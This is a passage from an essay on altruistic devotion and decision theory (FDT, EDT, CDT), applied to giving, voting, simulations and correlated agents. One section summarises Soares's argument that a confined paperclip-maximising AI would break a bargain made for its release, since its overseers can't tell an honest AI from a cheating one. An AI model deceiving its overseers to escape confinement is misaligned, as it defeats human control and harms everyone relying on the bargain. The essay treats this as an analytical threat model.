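Ruth saves 100 lives only if she keeps giving for 40 years. Suppose giving $10,000 a year is such a strain that she has a 10 per cent chance each year of stopping for good. On average she will give about $99,000, enough to save 25 people. If giving $5,000 a year reduced that chance to 1 per cent, she would give about $165,000 on average and save 41. These probabilities are invented, but they show how trying to give more each year can do less good overall.

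A reader of Demski's post raised this danger from experience. The reader had spent nine months trying to change from a lazy, detached academic into someone who makes an extraordinary effort. They achieved more in that time than in the rest of their life, but never managed to predict how hard they could work without a backlash. Taking responsibility for a global problem also used up more emotional energy than they realised. When an unrelated personal difficulty arose, they had too little left to deal with it, and then blamed themselves for neglecting something more important. The reader argued that people making a full effort would struggle to notice approaching burnout, or a better opportunity, because they have no slack, meaning spare time and energy.

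Demski answered that someone optimising for the best results over many years should include slack in the plan, because spare energy helps produce those results. He suspected that Soares, who worked far more than Demski's own 40 or so hours a week, had enough slack and planned for it. Demski added that a good optimiser keeps checking for traps, especially Goodhart's law, and prioritises avoiding them. For instance, a worker who aims for long hours may stop noticing whether the work achieves anything.

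This is a good answer in principle, but the reader's problem was not knowing how much slack they needed. Someone who underestimates it will collapse despite careful planning. If collapsing does much more harm than working slightly too little, anyone unsure should leave a generous margin. Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about holy madmen in general. A company is sometimes right to risk its existence on one project, but it should demand much more than a calculation that slightly favors the project, because such calculations are often wrong.

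A third participant proposed working in sprints, in which a person commits fully to a plan, then stops to review how it went and choose the next one. The holy madman commits without stopping to review, while the detached academic never fully commits to a plan. Sprints would help with the reader's difficulty, since a bad estimate would waste weeks instead of years.

Demski admitted that he could think of several occasions when he had done better, or would have done better, as a detached academic. He wasn't sure whether this caution was advice against being a holy madman or on how to be the right kind. The reader replied that the term was too vague to settle this. They had taken it to mean someone who allows themselves no comfort beyond what their work requires. By that definition, someone who saves energy for opportunities they can't yet foresee is making a serious effort but isn't a holy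 madman.

Ruth could follow Demski's advice by going to the theatre once a week to recover. But if she goes only for that reason, she should stop as soon as she finds a quicker way to rest. Paul would still go, because he likes the plays.

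## How does functional decision theory change the size of an agent's influence?

Ruth saves 100 lives by living as she does, and she alone gives up some evenings at the theatre. Other people may weigh the same considerations in the same way and reach the same decision. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Demski raised when he defended the holy madman, she should choose for all of them at once. That multiplies both the good she does and what she gives up.

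### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces the theory with a game between an agent and her psychological twin, who both know that they reason in exactly the same way. They are in separate rooms, can't communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

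Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent judges each act by what it causes, and nothing she does can affect her twin's choice. If her twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she defects, her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she judges each act by what she should expect on learning she had done it. If she learned she had cooperated, she would expect her twin to have cooperated too. Cooperating is therefore worth $1,000,000 and defecting only $1,000, so she cooperates.

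She also cooperates under FDT, but for a different reason. She regards her reasoning as a procedure that she and her twin both run, and asks which output would have the best results. If the output is "cooperate", they both cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. They call this subjunctive dependence, meaning that both results depend on the same mathematical function. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the other.

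EDT and FDT disagree when an agent's action is correlated with something that doesn't depend on her reasoning. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. According to the letter, the predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Under EDT she pays, because paying is proof that her house is sound. Under FDT she refuses, because her decision doesn't affect whether there are termites. An agent who follows EDT can therefore pay for evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about.

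### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define the choice of an agent who follows FDT as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(F = a))

- **x** is what the agent has observed.
- **P** contains the agent's probabilities for different states of the world, including what various mathematical functions will output.
- **G** is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. Some arrows stand for cause and effect, and others for dependence on the output of a function.
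- **A** is the set of available actions, and **a** is one of them.
- **F** is the variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own decision procedure, given P, G and x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write it as FDT(P, G, x) with the inputs underlined.)
- **do(F = a)** means setting F to a, updating everything that depends on F, and leaving the rest alone.
- **V** is the utility of the outcome, and **E** is its expected value.
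- **argmax** picks the action for which this expected value is highest.

In the game, arrows lead from F to both twins' choices, so setting F to "cooperate" changes both. CDT's formula uses do(Act = a) instead of do(F = a), where Act is the agent's own physical action. No arrow leads from that action to the twin's choice in the other room, so the twin's choice stays the same. EDT's formula has no "do" operator. The agent supposes that she has taken an action and considers every correlation, including those that don't reflect any dependence.

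An agent can use the FDT formula only if she already has a graph showing which things depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working out this graph from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. It is easy to draw the arrows for exact copies, but much harder for people who only resemble one another.

### Ten thousand voters

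Suppose a country holds a referendum on paying for mosquito nets abroad, and the proposal loses by 6,000 votes. Ruth supported it but stayed at home. If she alone had voted, it would have lost by 5,999, so by the standards of CDT her vote would have changed nothing. (Before the count, a causal decision theorist would also consider the small chance of a result close enough for one vote to decide.)

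Now suppose that Ruth and 9,999 other supporters stayed at home because they all ran the same decision procedure. If that procedure had led them to vote, the proposal would have won by 4,000 votes. Under FDT, Ruth should compare these two results, and weigh the value of the nets against 10,000 trips to a polling station instead of one. Under EDT, she should do the same if she regards her own choice as good evidence of what the other 9,999 will do.

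Yudkowsky and Soares give a smaller example in which ten agents can each pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know this about one another, each votes only if they already expect the other nine to. If they all follow FDT, each recognises that the others reason the same way, and they all vote.

The same reasoning can apply to one person on different days. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 but would pay $1,000 to skip any one visit to the gym. One visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting fit, so under CDT she always skips it. Under FDT, if next week's decision is just like today's, she is in effect choosing whether to go every week, so she goes.

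None of this gives Ruth any power over the other voters. Whether the swap test shows a larger influence depends on whose values we swap. If Ruth alone had loved opera instead of caring about malaria, the other 9,999 would have voted as before, and the count would have changed by one vote. If all 10,000 had loved opera, the change could have decided the referendum. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises the same issue about two robots with identical programs and experiences, and suggests that whether one robot controls both robots' actions depends on where it draws the boundary around "yourself".

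So the larger influence belongs to a way of reasoning and the values it starts from, and Ruth has it only jointly with everyone who shares both. Adding up each person's influence separately would count the same effect 10,000 times. Each of the 10,000 could truthfully say that the proposal would have lost if their shared procedure had led them to stay at home, but together they won only one referendum.

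### Does this favour the holy madman?

Suppose N people, including Ruth, use the same procedure to decide whether to devote their lives to preventing malaria. As before, each would give up 0.4 of a life and save 100. The total gain is N × (100 − 0.4), or 99.6N lives, which is positive for any N. If Ruth counts all lives equally, sharing the procedure makes her decision more important but doesn't change which choice is better.

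Functional decision theory can give a partly selfish person a reason to make this sacrifice. Suppose someone values their own life as much as the lives of 1,000 strangers. Acting alone, they would lose 0.4 of the value they place on their own life and save 100 strangers, which is worth only 0.1 to them, so they have no reason to do it. But if five such people share a decision procedure and all make the sacrifice, they save 500 strangers, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. Each still loses 0.4, and the losses of the other four, who are also strangers, hardly count. All five therefore do better by their own standards than if none had made the sacrifice.

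As in the twins' game, each of the five would most like the other four to do the work, but they can't reach different decisions. So FDT gives the holy madman a new argument, which might persuade people who care about strangers only a little. But it would persuade the man who valued himself as much as 8 billion other people only if there were about 32 million people like him and they could save 3.2 billion lives between them, which mosquito nets can't do.

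When the opportunities to do good are limited, sharing a decision with others can be a reason against devotion. Suppose only 1,000 deaths can still be prevented, and 10,000 people use the same decision procedure as Ruth. If all of them devote themselves, they lose the equivalent of 4,000 lives to save 1,000. Ten people would have been enough, but people who reason identically and can't communicate have no way to choose which ten.

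However, they can all leave the decision to chance if each makes her own random draw. If each devotes herself with a probability of 1 in 1,000, there will be ten volunteers on average. But nearly half the time there will be fewer than ten, and on average the volunteers will save about 875 people. An unnecessary volunteer wastes only 0.4 of a life, while each missing one leaves 100 people unsaved, so it is better to have too many. With a probability of about 1 in 500, they can expect to save 999 people and give up the equivalent of only 8 lives.

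They could also share the cost. At $4,000 a life, saving 1,000 people costs $4 million, which is $400 from each of the 10,000, or $10 a year over 40 years. Paul could afford this without missing a play. So if many people share a decision and the need is limited, FDT supports small, dependable gifts from all of them, which is much closer to a modest pledge than to the holy madman's life.

The number of people who share the decision also matters if they make up a large part of the world. Suppose that on an island of 1,000 people, 800 decide as Ruth does and devote themselves to saving the other 200. Together they would give up the equivalent of 320 lives, more than they could gain by saving all 200. Most of the value on the island is in how the 800 live, so they can't treat their own lives as a small sacrifice for improving everyone else's.

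If only 10,000 people on Earth share Ruth's procedure, they make up about one in 800,000 of the world's population. For groups of that size, Demski was right that the lives of all similar agents can be negligible compared with everyone else's. But Earth may contain only a tiny fraction of all the people who reason as Ruth does.

### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that people should take this possibility seriously. He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who think alike each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, while defecting gives the player $5. A player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.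 Players who think alike will probably decide the same way, and Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality."

Oesterheld thinks that people in distant parts of a large enough universe are playing a similar game. They can't communicate, but some of them think in similar ways and care about what happens elsewhere. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 unit to her and others like her, or she can help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. Somewhere else, a lover of art lives in a world rich in art and full of suffering, and faces the opposite choice. If they reason alike, each should help the other's cause, because doing so makes it more likely that the other does the same.

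Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit of such trades, everyone taking part should pursue the same weighted sum of all their values. They should even help cooperators who can't help them in return, because their decision to do so may be correlated with the decisions of other agents who can help them but whom they can't help.

If Ruth followed this advice completely, her own values would have less influence on what she did. She would be acting on a compromise among a vast number of agents, and her concern about malaria would be a tiny part of it. If she had cared about opera instead of malaria, she would have done almost the same things on Earth. Her values would affect the world through agents she will never meet, and only because many other agents share them.

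Oesterheld mostly uses EDT-style reasoning, since he treats one agent's cooperation as making another's more likely. He also mentions that an agent may be determining the rational choice for everyone in the game, which is closer to FDT. He doesn't think superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. In the referendum, for example, Ruth might learn far more about turnout from an opinion poll than from her own decision. Under FDT, the poll wouldn't settle how much her decision matters, because the other supporters' choices could still depend on the same procedure as hers.

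### A bet on the less likely theory

Most decision theorists prefer CDT to EDT, so they may see no reason to count distant agents. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2019) argues that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct, because more lives are at stake if EDT is correct.

In their example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected the altruist to take only box B, and is empty otherwise. Under CDT, she should take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the extra dose saves one more life. Under EDT, she should expect to save 9.9 lives by taking only box B and 1.1 by taking both, a difference of 8.8.

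Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in CDT and 1 per cent confident in EDT, and multiplies the number of lives at stake under each theory by her confidence in it. Taking both boxes is then better, by 0.99 to 0.088. Now suppose that 1,025 other people face the same choice, and that her taking only box B makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same. Under EDT, each of them adds 0.088 lives to the difference between the options, which brings it to 99. Under CDT, the difference is still one life, because she doesn't cause anyone else's choice. Weighted by her confidence, both differences are now 0.99, so the two options are equal, and with a few more people, taking only box B would be better.

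MacAskill and colleagues think the real number of similar people could easily be much larger than 1,025. They cite Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of the altruist. On one way of comparing infinite worlds, the stakes under EDT would then be unlimited, though they acknowledge that every theory of infinite value has serious problems.

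Similar agents don't always raise the stakes. In another of their examples, a donor has an evil twin who makes the same choices but gives half as much money to a cause that undoes the donor's good work. Under EDT, the twin halves the stakes of the donor's choice. They reply that a vast number of correlated agents would be very unlikely to cancel each other out so neatly.

The wager also requires people to hedge between decision theories in this way, and MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether they should. Someone unsure which decision theory is correct may be equally unsure which rule to use for hedging, and then which rule to use for choosing that rule.

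Their main argument is about EDT, but they say it also works for FDT, because FDT is also sensitive to non-causal connections between agents. This is true, but the numbers may be much smaller under FDT. EDT counts any correlation between her choice and those of the 1,025 people, while FDT counts only people whose choices depend on the same procedure as hers. Under FDT, people who tend to choose as she does because they share her temperament, but not her reasoning, don't add to her influence.

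In the simplest case, causal, evidential and functional decision theory all support Ruth's devotion, because saving 100 lives for 0.4 of her own is worthwhile whether she decides for one person or for a million. The wager therefore gives her no new reason for devotion in this case.

### Copies in simulations

Some of Ruth's copies might exist in computer simulations. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, considers what this would mean for altruists who prioritise the far future. Advanced civilisations might run many simulations of people who believe they are living on Earth today. Most of these would probably be short, since long ones need far more computing power. Help for people alive now would be repeated in every simulation that includes them, but work for the far future would achieve nothing in simulations that end before then.

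Ruth could spend her $400,000 on nets and save 100 people, or on AI safety and save an expected 400,000. The second figure uses Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population. Suppose she is certain that she has a million copies in short simulations detailed enough to include the people she helps, and that those people's lives matter as much as anyone's. Under functional decision theory, buying nets saves about 100 million people, while AI safety still saves only 400,000. Under causal decision theory, she concludes that she is almost certainly in a simulation herself. Nets save 100 people wherever she is, but AI safety has only about a one-in-a-million chance of helping anybody, so it saves an expected 0.4 people. Under either theory, nets do 250 times as much good as AI safety.

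The theories disagree if Ruth isn't sure that the simulations exist. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20 per cent. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she has a million simulated copies and an 80 per cent chance that she has none.

| | Nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, if she is 80 per cent sure she isn't simulated | 100 lives | 320,000 lives |
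| FDT, counting all her copies | about 20 million lives | 400,000 lives |

A 20 per cent chance of being simulated hardly changes the comparison under CDT, but it reverses the result under FDT, because a one-in-five chance of a million copies adds 200,000 copies on average. EDT gives the same figures as FDT here, since an exact copy's choice is perfectly correlated with her own. But Tomasik's reasoning fits FDT better, because he defines a copy as a physical structure whose high-level decision-making algorithms mirror one's own. He also uses CDT, by asking how likely a person is to be biological.

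These results depend on the invented figure of a million copies. Tomasik roughly estimates that work for the far future is still several orders of magnitude more important than helping people now. However, that advantage may not keep growing with the size of the future. A civilisation twice as large would have twice as many people to protect, but also twice the computing power. If it spent the same share of that power on simulating people like Ruth, she would have twice as many copies.

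Simulations could also increase the total sacrifice that devotion requires. If Ruth has a million simulated copies and devotes her life to AI safety, each copy also gives up 0.4 of a life. Together they lose the equivalent of 400,000 lives, which cancels the expected gain. With more than a million copies, her devotion would do more harm than good under FDT.

Some simulations might model only one mind in detail, or a few people at a party, and fill in everything else roughly. Tomasik excludes these when he estimates how much good people can do in simulations, since there would be no villagers for Ruth's nets to protect. The Ruth in such a simulation would still give up the theatre, but her sacrifice would achieve nothing, whether she gave her money to nets or to AI safety.

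### Universes richer than this one

Simulated people might also affect the world outside. In *Beyond astronomical waste*, Dai (2018) suggests that universes with far more resources than ours may contain simulations of our universe. If so, our descendants' decisions might have their largest effects in those universes. Our descendants might escape the simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also let them out, from kindness or because they want someone to talk to.

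Escaping from a simulation would be ordinary cause and effect, so even a follower of CDT could value it. But Dai also considers beings who work out what we will decide without simulating us step by step, and act on the answer. Our decision wouldn't cause theirs, so this kind of influence counts only under a theory such as EDT or FDT. Dai doesn't name either theory in the essay, though he had earlier proposed a related one, updateless decision theory.

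He doesn't recommend trying to influence other universes yet, because he expects mistakes to be easy and feedback impossible. He wants humanity to become better at philosophy first, and hopes that advanced AI systems will help by correcting their users' philosophical errors. A reader who later reviewed the essay agreed that nobody with a human brain should try to affect other universes on a large scale, but thought people could already ask which agents they were choosing on behalf of.

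## Can an inconsistent agent have this wider influence?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), Ruth's influence grows with the number of people who use the same decision procedure as her. Because Paul is so unsteady, it is less clear that he has a single procedure, or that anyone else shares it.

### Who counts as running the same procedure?

The choices of exact copies of an agent in the same situation clearly depend on the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares think a prediction also depends on the agent's reasoning if the predictor works through an accurate mental model of it. If the model contains mistakes, or the agent acts partly at random, they think the dependence becomes weaker but doesn't disappear.

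They also assume that a procedure always gives the same output for the same input. Paul donated in March but not in May, so either the inputs differed (perhaps there was a better appeal or a sunnier week) or something other than his procedure determined his choice. The more of these details his procedure depends on, the fewer people will ever run it on the same inputs.

Soares reduces this problem by distinguishing a whole person from the procedure they use to answer a simple question. Someone can let the wind on their face affect a choice, or can reduce the problem to a few facts and choose based only on those. In the second case, many other people could reach the same conclusion by the same steps. Paul's reasoning about whether nets or plays save more lives could therefore match that of millions of people, even though his life as a whole may match nobody's.

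Small differences between people may not matter much either. In Oesterheld's examples, one near-copy of a person has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the instructions in a different typeface. Their choices remain strongly correlated as long as these differences don't affect their reasoning.

### A model of partial correlation

Suppose N people, including Ruth, face the same choice. Let r be how much more likely each of the others is to choose an option if she chooses it than if she doesn't. Her choice then counts as about 1 + r(N − 1) choices. With N = 10,000, it counts as 10,000 choices if r is 1, about 101 if r is 0.01, and one if r is 0. This calculation is an illustration, and Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT does not include r.

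Even a very small r can matter if the stakes are very unequal. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or can also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. If she is right with probability p, leaving the $1,000 is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Soares notes that leaving the $1,000 is better whenever p is above 0.5005. This corresponds to an r of only 0.001, and a rather erratic person could be that predictable.

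In Hofstadter's 20-player game, cooperation pays only if 19 × $2 × r is more than $5, so the link must be much stronger, with r above about 0.13.

### What inconsistency does to the link

Suppose 10,000 people, including Paul, have heard the same argument about whether to give to the malaria charity this month. Each acts on its conclusion with probability s, and otherwise on a private mood that is equally likely to favour giving or not giving. If s is 0.1, each gives 55 per cent of the time when the argument favours giving and 45 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Each person is as unsteady as the agent with p = 0.55 in the step model.

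Under functional decision theory (FDT), everyone who weighs the argument is in effect choosing its conclusion. About 5,500 people give if the conclusion favours giving and 4,500 if it doesn't, so the conclusion changes the total by about 1,000 gifts.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), Paul asks what he should expect on learning that he gave. His gift is weak evidence about the argument's conclusion, because his mood may have prompted it, and the conclusion only weakly predicts what anyone else will do. If he had no idea beforehand what the argument would conclude, r is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and his gift counts as about 101 gifts.

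| Probability of acting on the argument (s) | Gifts that depend on the argument (FDT) | Gifts that one gift counts as (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | about 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 101 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under FDT, unsteadiness reduces the argument's effect on the other 9,999 people by the same proportion as its effect on Paul. Even when s is 0.1, the argument has 10,000 times as much effect through the whole group as through him alone. Unsteadiness reduces influence more under EDT. If Ruth always acts on the argument and everyone else is as unsteady as Paul, r is 0.1 for her, and her gift counts as about 1,001 gifts, ten times as many as Paul's.

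An inconsistent person's decisions on different days are also linked more weakly. Someone whose weeks all go the same way can treat this week's trip to the gym as a decision about all 52 weeks. If going this week makes each of the other 51 visits only 10 percentage points more likely, the decision counts as about six visits.

The moods considered so far were particular to one person, but people often share their inconsistencies. Many people break the independence axiom in the same way when they face the Allais puzzle, and anyone who does so has good reason to expect others to do the same. An exact copy of Paul in the same circumstances would forget his donation in the same month, so r is 1 for the two of them, as it would be for two copies of Ruth. The link between two agents depends on how alike they are, and they can be alike without being coherent.

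People can behave alike without their values having any influence, though. If 10,000 people all forget to give in December, regardless of what they care about, their values have no effect on what happens that month. But if a television appeal makes them all generous on the same evening, and they give to whatever they care about most, their shared values determine where the money goes and what it achieves, even though their shared mood affects when they give.

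Even then, FDT may not count such a case. If the appeal gives each of them a reason to consider, their procedures still determine what they do. If it just produces an urge that they follow without thinking, the gifts don't depend on the output of any shared reasoning, and only EDT would let Paul count them.

### Why the other side has to be able to tell

Paul's moods also make him harder to cooperate with. Suppose Ruth offers to match his gifts, but has to set the money aside beforehand and does so only in months when she expects him to give. If she can't predict when he will give, her decision doesn't depend on his. He may give generously in June and find that she has set nothing aside.

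Soares believes that humans lack this kind of link with a very capable AI, however good its decision theory is. He was answering people who hoped that an AI following FDT, or something like it, would be considerate towards others and leave humanity a share of the universe. Such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock can't respond.

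He imagines people who have confined an AI that wants only paperclips. They offer to release it if it will later give them half the universe. They inspect its code, don't fully understand it, and estimate a 50 per cent chance that it will keep the bargain. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than their alternatives, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that was going to cheat, because it would have looked the same to them. The AI therefore gains nothing by keeping the bargain, and ends up with half as many paperclips as it would have by cheating.

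People might be fairly good at telling safe AIs from dangerous ones in general and still fail here, because their decision has to depend on what this particular AI would do. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could probably build a safe one and wouldn't need to bargain.

Soares thinks a smaller request doesn't help much. A single star system is such a tiny part of the reachable universe that the AI might give one up for even a minute chance that the humans' decision had depended on its own. But he thinks the AI could become confident enough to refuse, given evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, or a chance of roughly 1 in 4 × 10²². It could get that evidence by studying how the humans had reached their decision and seeing that they had looked in the wrong place.

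This is a strong argument against relying on an AI's goodwill, but it has little to do with coherence. Ruth would be cheated as easily as Paul, because neither of them understands the AI. Being more consistent wouldn't help them predict what the AI will do, though it might make them easier for the AI to predict.

### Many weak links

Oesterheld's case for cooperation in a large universe avoids this difficulty because nobody has to inspect anyone else. It depends on agents reasoning about cooperation in similar ways. He accepts that 99.99 per cent of agents may make decisions about cooperating that are uncorrelated with ours, and that the correlation with the rest may be weak. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

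This calculation multiplies a small probability by a large number, as did the long shots that made Ruth's gift to AI safety look fanatical. Her gift, though, would almost certainly have achieved nothing. In this case, if the link exists and the billion decisions are otherwise mostly independent of one another, the number of extra cooperators will almost certainly be close to 10 million, so the main uncertainty is whether the link exists.

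Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld doubts that many would, because evolution is unlikely to favour agents who reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion. In a large group, the average link can also be only slightly negative, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Among 10,000 agents who are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, the average r can't be lower than −1/9,999, which makes 1 + r(N − 1) zero. So negative links could at worst cancel the average agent's wider influence, while positive links could multiply it by 10,000.

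Paul can take part in this only if he acts for the right reasons. Oesterheld explains that when an agent does something because of a particular consideration, its choice is not evidence about what others will do if they don't know or care about that consideration. If Paul helps a distant cause because he has followed the argument for cooperation, his choice is evidence about others who have followed it, but if he helps because he is in a good mood, it is evidence only about people with similar moods.

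Soares also doubts that distant friends would rescue humanity by offering a paperclip-making AI something in exchange for sparing it. They would have to offer the AI more than it would gain from using the resources itself, and whatever they offered could probably do more good in a universe without such an AI. This objection is about whether a particular trade is worthwhile, so it leaves open whether the agents' decisions are correlated.

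### Is there a fact about what depends on what?

All of this assumes that r has a definite value, which several philosophers doubt under FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, among other things, because the theory requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods. Say Ruth's procedure outputs "vote". To consider the alternative, she has to suppose that it outputs "stay at home", which is as false as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so her supposition implies that the referendum on nets is both won and lost.

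A defender can reply that Ruth doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, and that people can reason well about mathematical questions they haven't settled. For example, someone who doesn't know the hundredth digit of π can still say which bets will pay if it is 7.

This reply leads to another problem, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at whether a person has a gene that usually goes with taking both boxes. If Ruth asks what she should expect on learning her procedure's output, "take one box" is evidence that she lacks the gene and that the closed box is full, so she would take one box. But FDT was supposed to ignore genes, because they don't depend on anyone's reasoning, so treating the output as merely unknown turns FDT into a version of EDT.

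To avoid this, defenders need to say how one procedure would change if another did, without relying on how often their outputs match. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this question has an answer for two brothers, or for successive versions of the same chatbot. A decision theorist replied that people could build precisely defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do. That may be true, but until one is generally accepted, the theory gives clear values of r only for exact copies and for people with no connection at all, and Paul is somewhere between the two.

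Bentham's Bulldog also imagines two predictors who always make the same predictions, one by checking the gene and the other by simulating the person. Under FDT an agent should take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second, though the boxes contain the same amounts in both cases. The best reply is that a gene and a simulation may agree about everyone tested so far and then disagree about someone who starts to reason differently. This reply works for any realistic gene, but not if the two methods are certain to agree about everybody, as they are in the example.

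In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill questions whether there is a fact about which procedure a physical object is running. He describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The calculator computes the opposite of each sum if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the usual sums in a different notation if it means "positive", and nothing inside the machine settles which it means.

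One reply is that both calculators have to work out the same sum before displaying anything, so their outputs depend on a common step whichever description we choose. Another is that many philosophers think whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain is computing, so they also need a way to tell which computation that is. These replies make the objection less damaging to FDT in particular, but neither includes a method for counting the people who share Paul's procedure. Millions of people run it if we describe it as "give when an appeal moves you", but perhaps nobody else does if we describe it as "give after choir practice, when the leaflet has a photograph and the rent isn't due".

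### Does the theory give bad advice?

Other objections concern what the theory recommends. In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The one on the left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the one on the right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because a simulation showed her taking the box on the right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Under FDT, the agent should take the box with the bomb.

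Defenders answer that people disposed to take the left box will almost never find a bomb in it, while people disposed to take the right box will nearly always pay $100. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the first disposition may be better to have, but denies that this makes it rational for someone who can see the bomb to choose burning to death. The two sides may partly be answering different questions, one about which acts are rational and the other about what kind of agent to be or to build. Some people who favour causal decision theory (CDT) as an account of rational acts wouldn't build an AI that always followed it. The second question matters more for an agent's influence, because other people and predictors respond to the agent's dispositions.

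Schwarz's example shows how sharing a procedure could make someone's life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the procedure's output were "no children", the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he has children and is miserable, whereas under CDT he has none. A defender of FDT could say that a family that always followed CDT would have died out before he was born. But he has already been born, and Schwarz thinks only the choice he still faces should matter to him.

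Schwarz suggests a simpler way to get cooperation, which is to care about other people. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, an agent who cares about her twin's winnings as much as her own does better by cooperating whatever the twin does, so she needs neither FDT nor any correlation between their choices. Likewise, Ruth values strangers' lives as much as her own, so she would save 100 of them even if nobody else reasoned as she does.

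Bentham's Bulldog says he knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT. But Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends it with new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, although Levinstein apparently doesn't follow the theory himself.

### What remains without FDT

If FDT is wrong and EDT is right, most of the wider influence remains. An evidential decision theorist needs only the probability of what others will do given her own act, and doesn't have to decide what counts as the same procedure. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain why this probability might be the right one to use. Someone working out how well things will go if she performs an act wants to consider only the worlds in which she performs it, and the probability of a fact in those worlds is its probability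 given the act. Oesterheld likewise presents his argument as working under most alternatives to CDT.

EDT may even suit Paul better, because it also counts shared moods and habits if they make his choice evidence about other people's. Knowing his own motives would help too, because if he can tell that he is giving because of the argument rather than a mood, he learns the argument's conclusion. In the group where everyone acts on the argument a tenth of the time, this raises r from 0.01 to 0.1, so his gift counts as about 1,001 gifts instead of 101.

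As in the referendum, however, the whole group, not Paul alone, has the larger effect, whichever decision theory is right. The theories differ on whether he should consider that effect when deciding what to do.

Even under CDT, Paul could sometimes affect many choices at once by deciding early enough. Oesterheld imagines someone who learns that a being will copy him atom by atom tonight, and that he and 19 copies will play Hofstadter's game tomorrow for a thousand times the usual stakes. A follower of CDT who waited until tomorrow to decide would defect, as would his copies, and each would get $5,000. But if he can firmly commit to cooperating tonight, while there is only one of him, he causes all the copies to cooperate, and each gets $38,000. Suppose Paul is in this position, and his resolutions last until morning only 55 per cent of the time. If the copies wake in identical circumstances,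 they will all keep the resolution or all forget it, so making it raises his expected winnings from $5,000 to $23,150.
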